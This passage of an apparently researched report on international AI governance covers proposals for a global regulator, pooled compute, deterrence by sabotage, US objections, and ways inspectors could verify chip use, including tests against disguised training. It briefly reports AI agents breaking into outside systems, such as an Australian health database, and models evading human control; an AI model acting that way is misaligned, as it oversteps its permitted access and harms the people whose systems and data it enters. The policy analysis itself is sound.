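In May 2026, OpenAI backed a different arrangement: an international AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. Citing Bloomberg, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body would develop safety benchmarks, share information on risks and weaknesses, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. It would also keep the two governments talking when relations were poor.

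The attraction is a single forum that would include both leading countries without waiting for the rest of the UN. It could take over the network's testing methods and the new incident channel, which now have different members. But its reported functions are convening and setting standards, and do not include the inspections that OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023. Although the headline calls it a "watchdog", members could apparently ignore its benchmarks.

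American leadership also makes the offer less attractive to China, which has just founded an organisation in Shanghai. OpenAI would benefit from leadership by its home government, whose standards it can influence more easily than Chinese or European ones. This gives other countries a reason to ask who would write the benchmarks and run the tests, though it does not make the plan a bad one.

### Building advanced AI in one shared project

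A more ambitious idea is to end the race by allowing only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such an institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Member states would fund the consortium together, ban advanced AI development everywhere else and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow systems.

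The plan would change the incentives for safety. At present, a company that delays a model for six months to test it risks losing customers to a rival. A single project would have no rival, so it could delay a model without that risk. Miotti and his two co-authors did not try to show that governments would accept the necessary ban. He has since campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

People often compare a joint AI project to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where European states share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. The comparison works for cost sharing. But CERN publishes its results, whereas a joint AI project would have to protect its model weights from theft, including by the governments that sent the staff. Researchers who went home after three years would also take a good deal of knowledge with them. And if everyone relied on one laboratory,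 there would be no independent team to notice its mistakes.

A smaller version would leave China out. The 2025 proposal for an "IAEA for AI", which would tie chip sales to certified national rules, also includes an American-led project with allied governments and companies. This could reduce racing among American and allied laboratories, but it would do little about the race with China and might intensify it if Beijing saw the project as a bid for permanent advantage.

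### Putting most frontier compute under shared control

In another design, an international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier compute in a small number of secure facilities and coordinate development inside them. It would limit how capable the models could become and adjust those limits as safety research advanced. Outside the facilities, the organisation and its members would track chips and stop anyone from training or running a model beyond the limits.

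The main advantage is that an organisation operating the data centres could see which programs were running, so it would not have to search for most of what it oversees. Inspectors who visit hundreds of private data centres have to work out what each one is doing, and developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites. The organisation could also monitor how people used finished models, which a limit on training does not cover.

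The design borrows its decision-making method from the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1952. France and West Germany placed coal and steel, both needed for war, under a High Authority that could bind companies directly. This would make secret rearmament difficult, and neither country had to rely on the other's promises. The Community is the best precedent for a small supranational body with power over a strategic industry. But it regulated mines and steelworks without taking them over. Its members were also rebuilding after a war under American protection, while the United States and China are rivals with no comparable pressure to cooperate.

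Whoever controlled the facilities would have extraordinary power. The design therefore gives each member its own means of stopping the work, including shared off-switches and, in an extreme case, intervention by one state alone. This protects members against a takeover of the organisation, but a member could also press a switch by mistake or as blackmail. If each of twenty members had an independent 1% chance of doing so each year, the annual chance that at least one would do so would be about 18%. Requiring five members to act together would make false alarms much rarer, but would also make it easier for a few governments to protect an abuse of power.

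Supporters suggest that France, the United Kingdom and the EU could start a coalition open to others. These countries have research talent and, through the Netherlands, some control over the machines that make chips, but they have little frontier compute. Until American companies transferred their compute to the organisation, it would be a good research centre but not what its name implied.

### Mutual deterrence as the alternative

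States might instead restrain each other by threats, without any organisation. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI.

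"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence in which governments watch their rivals' AI projects through espionage and sabotage any attempt to gain a decisive military advantage, first by hacking and perhaps later by physically attacking data centres or their power supply. Each government knows that its rival would do this, so neither makes the attempt. The paper argues that this situation already exists to some degree, because data centres are large and easy to attack. To make it more stable, the paper proposes that governments announce in advance what would provoke a response, build data centres away from cities and allow more transparency.

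Deterrence has an advantage over a treaty because no state has to sign anything. A government that distrusts international inspectors can rely on its own spies. Deterrence also lets either of two great powers punish the other without needing the other's vote, as it would under a pact between them.

But nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, while a government would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before it was certain of the danger. Let *p* be the chance that the project would leave the government at its rival's mercy, *L* the loss if that happened, and *C* the loss from carrying out sabotage, including from retaliation. If sabotage is sure to work, it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. For a secret cyberattack *C* is small, so a government might launch one on slight suspicion. A missile strike on a nuclear power could do the government almost as much damage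 as losing the race, so it would make sense only when *p* was close to 1, by which time it might be too late. The likely result is frequent minor sabotage and threats of larger attacks that are not credible.

Governments may also fail to notice the danger in time, because recursive self-improvement could happen in an ordinary-looking data centre. Destroying the building would not destroy copies of the weights elsewhere. Even if deterrence kept two countries' models at about the same level, each would still have a reason to deploy them in its economy and army faster than the other.

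Supporters of pooled compute would keep part of this system, since each member could still stop the joint facilities. But members would also have evidence they all accepted about what was happening inside the facilities, whereas under deterrence alone, a government has to guess from intelligence reports whether a rival is testing a medicine or preparing for war.

### Who is left out

Small agreements lack the legitimacy of a UN institution, where countries without a frontier developer would have a voice. In May, Bessent told CNBC that the United States would put its own practices and values into the guardrails under discussion with China and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Governments that had no say in the rules have less reason to enforce them, especially if they think the rules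 also protect American companies from competition.

Separate clubs could also become rival blocs. If a Chinese-led group and an American-led group wrote different standards, neither would readily accept the other's tests, and the race between the two countries would become one between alliances. The founding members of WAICO and the testing network suggest such a split, but an incomplete one, since Kenya belongs to both. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the Shanghai agreement in July and the Nordic leaders' Call in September, so some governments evidently see no need to choose a side.

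Supporters usually reply that a club can widen once its rules work. The Coal and Steel Community grew into an EU of 27 members, and the world trade system began with 23 countries in the 1940s and now has 166. But China spent fifteen years negotiating its entry and joined largely on terms that others had written. A club on AI could reduce this problem by publishing clear conditions for membership at the start and giving outsiders a non-voting seat while it drafted its rules.

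This reply is fairly convincing for incident reports and testing methods, which become more useful as more countries take part. It is less convincing for a joint project or pooled compute, because the founders would have to share control of their most valuable technology with later members. A club may also widen too slowly. The trade system took decades to widen, and if AI automates AI research within a few years, a club's first members might make its most important decisions alone.

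## The case against any global regulator

Some people object to all of these bodies, however many countries belong to them. Nearly all of these critics accept some rules, but most think that national governments, or the companies themselves, should oversee frontier models, and that a global regulator would do more harm than good. The US administration is the most powerful opponent, and its refusal matters especially because so many frontier developers are American.

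### What the administration told the UN

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 (Roll Call, *Factbase Transcripts*) that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so he was rejecting global control of the whole technology, including systems far less capable than people.

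Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, quotes Trump calling AI amazing, "but we have to be careful". Trump also said the government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council the next day that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). He also said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). This position leaves room for dialogue, and at around the same time Washington agreed to its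 incident channel with Beijing.

The position is older than the Hugging Face incident. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international organisations to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*.

The administration offers other countries access to American technology, but no vote on the rules for developing it. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity in June 2026 and urged governments to seek "innovation sovereignty". He meant that a country should judge its independence by whether it contributes to new breakthroughs, and should pursue that independence through partnerships among free-market economies instead of trying to build every part of the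 technology at home. Kratsios similarly told allies in the Council that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits.

### Giving rivals a brake

Trump argued at the UN that whoever masters AI first wins. His administration's 2025 action plan called victory in the AI race a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. If that is right, a country in the lead would be foolish to let anyone else decide how fast it may go. Any global body worth having would include China. Chinese officials could use safety reviews to delay American models, pass on what inspectors saw, or vote for strict limits while a secret project at home ignored them. A free press and independent courts would probably expose violations by American companies, but Chinese violations might stay hidden.

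How much of its lead a country would lose under a common rule depends on the rule. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and every new model has to wait two months for a safety review. If Chinese developers wait as well, the lead is still six months. If they evade the review and the American delays add up, the lead is gone after three models. A ceiling on capability is worse for the leader, because even a rival that obeyed it would catch up once it reached the ceiling. The argument from national advantage is therefore much stronger against a treaty that halts development than against common tests.

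Some of the people who run the leading companies do not accept that they have to race. ABC News reported that Altman told the Council that beating competitors was no reason for rash decisions and that OpenAI was not locked into a race that forced it to make them. Amodei had already called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details, and until someone does, their support commits them to little.

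A better reply is that winning the race to superintelligent AI has no value if the winner loses control of it. A president who thought that likely would want limits on American developers as well as Chinese ones. But the fear of cheating would remain. The argument depends largely on two factual questions, both examined below: whether inspectors could catch a hidden training run, and whether Beijing would let them try.

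### Elected governments and foreign officials

The argument from sovereignty would hold even if countries were not racing to develop AI. Americans who dislike how their government regulates AI can vote it out, and a company can challenge a rule in court. Neither has much recourse against the staff of an international agency or the foreign governments that appoint them. Countries also disagree about how much risk to accept for faster growth or better medicine, and it is not obvious that diplomats should make that choice for everyone. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account of the 2025 speech, describes its message as a refusal to let the UN dictate American policy.

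Russia takes a similar position, but without the appeal to voters. Its deputy ambassador told the Council in September that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

National accountability works well for citizens of the country where a developer is based, but much less well for people elsewhere, whom its models may also harm. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister revealed on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government database of health statistics. Australians cannot vote out the American government or rewrite American law.

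On 24 November, Guterres again argued for outside scrutiny, calling for common ways to evaluate and verify risks, with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account.

His examples partly support the opponents, however. National or regional regulators approve new medicines, and national regulators license reactors. A UN agency sets international aviation standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but it does not license the airlines. A similar AI body would audit governments and leave them to supervise companies. That would answer much of the objection about foreign officials, provided each government had a capable regulator.

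### What the White House offers instead

The administration's own arrangements rely on companies' cooperation. An executive order in June encouraged developers of advanced AI to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts specified 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

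On 29 September, a week after his UN address, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord again uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, and it covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

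| Layer | What the company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from entering other systems in unintended ways | Minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | 31 December 2026 |
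| Outside auditor | Assess the controls independently | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company acts on them | Reviews in January 2027 |

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports the year-end dates. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports the date for the standards. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also describes the board reviews.

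The accord's measures have no legal force, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The signatories and the White House interpret the accord differently. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

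The accord still has advantages over a treaty. The two sides went from signing to setting dates in about nine weeks, and outside auditors may soon work in companies that no UN inspector has entered. The clause about entering other systems also responds to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into outsiders' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

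But each company chooses its own auditor, which reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board. Companies hire their financial auditors too, but the law requires listed American companies to be audited, and federal regulators oversee the auditors. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team would not have solved that problem, because staff had already given warnings. A board committee might have solved it if it had been willing to overrule the executives.

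Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, argued against self-policing in the Security Council, saying that the company leaders themselves were warning that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster.

The claim that elected governments are accountable is also hard to test when voters cannot see what their government does. In September a group of organisations asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, so that Congress could use it in writing the law. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that a democracy needs public oversight of the government's own reviews. This criticism applies more to the present arrangements than to national regulation. Congress could make the audits compulsory and publish the framework without giving any power to a foreign official.

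### Too much power in one place

Opponents also fear that a global regulator could become too powerful. To enforce a limit on training, it would need to know where the world's powerful chips were and what people were doing with them. It could decide which companies and countries were allowed to build the most valuable technology available. A developer who suffers under a bad national regulator can move abroad or point to a country that does better. Nobody could do either under a single world regulator, and if a government or a company captured it, the harm would be worldwide. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in a 2023 essay that if AI really is that powerful, restricting it to a few approved organisations gives them enormous power over everyone else.

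A more ordinary worry is that the industry would capture the regulator. A company with thousands of staff can afford licences and inspections that would ruin a start-up, so it may welcome rules that keep competitors out. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear for this purpose. A high threshold would protect small companies, because only the largest developers would be inspected, but it would give less protection to a company trying to become one of the largest.

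Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also worries about concentration, but the concentration that already exists. According to Xinhua, he told the Council about the gap between a few companies or countries and the rest, and about an asymmetry between attackers and defenders. When only a few laboratories have the best models, a hospital or a small software company depends on them for its defence. If it can download a model, it can run it on its own computers and look for weaknesses before an attacker does. Nobody can cut off its access either, which matters to foreign users after the American block on two Anthropic models in June. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so Delangue has a commercial interest in this view, but many researchers without one share it. In a 2023 joint statement organised by Mozilla, signatories including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng argued that public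 access and scrutiny make AI safer.

Delangue only partly opposes global oversight. He asked the Council for stronger disclosure standards and the sharing of agent traces, which somebody would have to impose. He objects to concentrating control of the technology itself, whether in a few companies or in an international agency.

Openness helps attackers as well, and publishing weights is irreversible. Outsiders can also strip the safeguards from an open model. For today's models, openness may still do more good than harm, since defenders outnumber attackers and can share what they learn. But that depends on how quickly people can repair a weakness once a model has found it, and hospitals, for example, are often slow to update their software. The argument for openness is much weaker for superintelligence, because if a system could cause a catastrophe merely by running, giving everyone a copy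 would make control nearly impossible.

In response to the wider fear, supporters of oversight argue that power would also be concentrated without a regulator, because a handful of companies and two governments would make the most important decisions. The danger depends heavily on the regulator's design, since an agency that evaluates a few dozen models is much less frightening than one that controls most of the world's compute. The discussion below examines evidence on whether voting rules, courts and limited mandates can keep such a body honest.

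### A danger nobody can measure

Trump made the fourth argument most bluntly. He told the Assembly that the people who now predict that AI will kill everyone are the same people who said global warming would do so within 12 years. The comparison is poor, because the 2018 UN report he was referring to warned about the harm from passing 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming and did not predict that everyone would be dead.

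The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case in a 2024 essay, arguing that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there is no such record for extinction by AI, and no accepted theory from which to calculate the chance. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a government should restrict people's freedom on that basis. They favour measures that would help in many possible futures, such as better defences and more evidence about what AI is doing. Delangue makes the related complaint that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were a person frighten the public and should not drive decisions.

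People who reason well may never agree on whether a global regulator is justified, because their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ so widely. Suppose a regulator would cut that risk by a tenth. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would expect it to fall by one percentage point, which would justify a great deal of expense and intrusion. If the estimate is instead one in 10,000, the expected reduction is one in 100,000, and even a small chance that the regulator became tyrannical could outweigh it.

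The UN's scientific panel replies that waiting for clear evidence may mean waiting too long. Borenstein summarizes its September brief as describing a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Some developers say much the same. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because lawyers fill a prospectus with every risk that might later lead to a lawsuit. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence because models evaded human control in practice, though none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe.

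Uncertainty about the danger is also a stronger objection to some proposals than to others. A halt that might last for decades would be a very serious mistake if superintelligence turned out to be distant or easy to control. Shared incident reports and common tests would be a small burden by comparison, and would help to show who is right about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want more evidence of this kind. Governments could collect it without a global regulator, but if each kept its findings secret, none would know whether the others had seen the same warning signs.

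## Can inspectors verify how computing power is used?

The case for refusing a common limit on AI depends partly on whether a rival could hide a large training run. Most plans for detecting one start with chips, because chips must be made, shipped, powered and cooled. Very few companies make good ones. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A frontier model also takes thousands of chips, so nobody can build one at home.

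*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, divides the inspectors' work into checking what known chips are doing and making sure that nobody keeps a large stock of unknown ones. It describes six largely independent ways to do this: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each could in principle verify compliance alone, so a government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. According to the paper, cheats could probably get around the three technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. The three that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

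*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to find, because a training run can increasingly be split across several data centres, none of which has to look suspicious, but the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to monitor. Scher and Thiergart wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the development of superintelligence halted and so would like verification to be possible, but they acknowledge that most of the methods they describe need years of work.

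### How many chips are worth an inspection

The Institute's draft treaty sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and a developer gets 40% of that in practice because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, then *N* chips perform *N* × 4 × 10^14 operations a second. They would reach the ceiling in 10^24 / (*N* × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
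|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years |
| 100 | About 9½ months |
| 1,000 | About 29 days |
| 10,000 | About 3 days |
| 100,000 | About 7 hours |

(The earlier figure of two years for sixteen H100s assumed a faster but less precise number format.)

A site with 100,000 chips needs continuous monitoring because it could finish about a hundred forbidden runs between monthly visits. A site with 1,000 chips could barely finish one in that time, so a visit every week or two might be enough. A cluster of 16 chips is too small to justify a visit. The draft sets the limit for unmonitored clusters at 16 chips partly because sixty clusters of that size working together would nearly match the 1,000-chip site.

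The inspectors' workload depends heavily on the ceiling. If it were 10^26 FLOP, every time in the table would be a hundred times longer. The 1,000-chip site would need eight years to reach the ceiling, so inspectors could ignore it. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand chips running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, sixteen times the draft treaty's ceiling. Under the treaty, inspectors would therefore have to catch much smaller projects than these methods were designed for.

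### Sales records and a register of chips

Inspectors can start by using chip makers' production and sales records, along with customs data, to learn who first bought each chip. This requires access to company files but not to any data centre. Companies already keep these records, so this step needs no new technology.

A register goes further by requiring owners to declare where their chips are now. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to detect any removal. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors into the buildings. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records with power consumption data, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to find undeclared chips.

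Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, if members updated the register every 90 days, as the draft treaty requires, the stock would grow by about a third between updates.

No international register exists, so the best evidence on how well one might work comes from American export controls on chips, and it is not encouraging. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025, and US officials suspect that some were sent to China. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later said that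 it had identified substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not published how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Nvidia's first audit of its own customer missed about 50,000 chips, even if every chip was in a warehouse. Under the table's assumptions, that many chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about fourteen hours.

Nvidia's main leverage over Megaspeed was to stop selling to it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US senators in December 2026 that the company had halted shipments after Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let staff inspect some boxed equipment, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed after that. An inspector with a legal right to open the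 boxes would have been in a stronger position than a supplier worried about a customer.

Analysts can also find signs of smuggling without entering any building. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, describes the gap only as consistent with smuggling, since customs records can disagree for innocent reasons. Grunewald gives the example of a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total. Comparing sales with electricity supply would have raised suspicion early.

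People disagree about the total. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Part of the difference is that Grunewald includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which was generally legal. Because chips can be rented this way, owners would have to declare their customers to a register as well as their chips' locations. Otherwise, the register could correctly list a chip in Malaysia without showing that a company in Hangzhou was using it.

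The lessons of export controls apply only in part. The controls ban Chinese companies from buying chips they want for ordinary business, and Beijing has little reason to help enforce them. If China joined an agreement, its companies could use declared chips openly, so fewer of them would need smugglers. A government planning a secret project would still need them, however, and smuggling networks already exist. Malaysia and Singapore have stepped up their investigations, and prosecutors have brought charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the servers in that one case would have enough computing power to reach the treaty's ceiling in about four days. A register would also be incomplete from the start, because it would not include chips that smugglers had already delivered.

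### What satellites can show

Large data centres are easier to find than loose chips, and analysts can study them by satellite without the owner's permission. Free images show when builders clear land and finish roofs. According to Epoch AI's methodology, analysts buy sharper images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, to count the fans on a cooling unit. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so analysts can use the amount of cooling to estimate roughly how much power the computers inside can use.

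Epoch AI's November 2026 study of a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of the method. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) excluded the north zone because its few cooling towers make powerful AI chips unlikely there. In the other two zones, they found four apparently complete buildings with enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

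Epoch AI then had to work out whether the buildings were in use. Some images showed coloured ghosting around the cooling fans, which appears when the fans are turning. Another showed what looked like water vapour above the towers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated record of the site, also mentions cars parked outside one building. Epoch AI concluded that three of the four buildings were in operation. It assumed that about 76% of the racks were in use, a figure reported for the wider area, and arrived at an estimate of 170 megawatts.

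The roof hides the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred the models from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. They estimated that there are about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

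The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Although this nearly fourfold range matters a lot when comparing Chinese and American strength, it makes little difference to an inspector checking a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. On the assumptions in the table, the site would reach the ceiling in about nineteen hours at the low end and five at the high end, so it would need continuous monitoring in either case.

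The estimate cannot show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions, or who is renting them. It also relied on Huawei's documents and a local government announcement, which would not be available for a secret site. The method works best for very large sites. Horinger uses about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so a thousand similar chips would need only about 1.5 megawatts and could fit in one part of an ordinary data centre.

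Estimates for a whole country are even less reliable. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 data-centre facilities in China and put their capacity at over 24 gigawatts, but found that published estimates differed by a factor of fifteen. Satellites can therefore help inspectors decide where to go, but they cannot prove that a country has declared everything.

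### Inspectors inside the building

Inspectors with access to a site can count the chips, trace the cables, read the logs and ask the staff what they are working on. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that these simple methods would already make it extremely difficult to run unapproved training unnoticed. This is fairly convincing for a declared data centre where inspectors work every day, since many employees would have to keep the secret, but the methods do not help with sites that inspectors don't know about.

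Scher and Thiergart also think that physical access can often make up for missing technology. One of their more promising ideas requires access to the hardware but not to the developer's code. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model that answers in text sends out very little. Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but limit how much data the group exchanges with anything outside it. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a larger training run. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, though it has not yet been put into practice.

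A site restricted in this way could not carry out large training runs, even those the rules allowed, so the restriction would suit data centres that only serve finished models.

### Telling training from other work

Inspectors might also learn what chips are doing from how they behave, without reading any code. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power. Researchers have used a public set of such records to identify training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But those customers were not trying to hide anything, and the same paper noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested the method against people who were.

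Three teams have published such tests since then. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used sensors already built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar readings once a second. They ran 162 different jobs on nine kinds of chip and built a program to recognise AI training from the readings. Over five rounds, they tried to fool the program and used the results to improve it.

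In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current millions of times a second. Their main set has 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI jobs. They added 680 recordings of disguised training.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of sensor, but its program learned only what permitted work looks like. The program flagged anything else, so it didn't need examples of forbidden training.

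| Test | Result on ordinary work | Result on disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, built-in sensors | 98.2% accuracy overall, with 3.1% false positives | 43% to 87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, outside sensor | 97% accuracy on models the program had not seen | At least 99% caught for three kinds of disguise; 48% to 88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
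| Kimpson, outside sensor | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged |

These are good results for such a young field. Disguising training also slowed it by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's test. At 69%, a site with 1,000 chips would need about three months instead of one to reach 10^24 FLOP. The delay matters much less for a site with 100,000 chips, which would need about 23 hours instead of seven.

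False alarms are harder to manage at scale. If inspectors checked 100,000 chips once a day, a false-positive rate of 3.1% would produce about 3,100 false alarms a day. They would not have to follow up each one, since a forbidden run at a large site would probably set off alarms on thousands of chips at once. But an innocent change could do the same, because a program like Kimpson's flags any unfamiliar work, and a company launching a new product might start such work across an entire data centre. The largest computers in Rahman and Tajdari's test had eight chips, so there is little evidence on what pattern of alarms a large site would produce.

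Each method also depends on something the operator might interfere with. The built-in sensors do not slow the chip, whereas a more detailed monitoring tool makes the same work take 13 to 54 times as long. But software under the operator's control reports the readings, so inspectors can trust them only if special hardware protects them. An outside sensor avoids this problem, but someone has to attach it to the machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect inspectors would have to stay on site.

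Kimpson's method relies on accurate recordings of permitted work. When one kind of permitted work was missing from them, the program's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. Such an alarm would be useless, but inspectors would notice the problem. If forbidden training got into the recordings, the program could miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording session closely and repeat it whenever the permitted work changed.

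The tests also covered a limited range of work. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Developers also increasingly train models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks. During much of that training, the chips generate text exactly as they do for a customer. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings do not include this kind of training, so it is unclear how well their sensor would distinguish it from ordinary use.

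### Checking the accounts by repeating a sample

Inspectors could ask the operator to declare what its chips did and then repeat part of the work to check, instead of guessing from the chips' power use. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator logs every job, inspectors confirm a sample, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

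Forbidden runs are hardest to detect at the largest sites. On the assumptions in the table, a forbidden run would use about 8% of a year's computing at a site with 1,000 chips, which would be difficult to hide in the accounts. At a site with 100,000 chips it would use only 0.08%, so the accounts would have to balance almost perfectly to reveal it. Raising the ceiling to 10^26 FLOP would increase the larger site's figure to about 8%.

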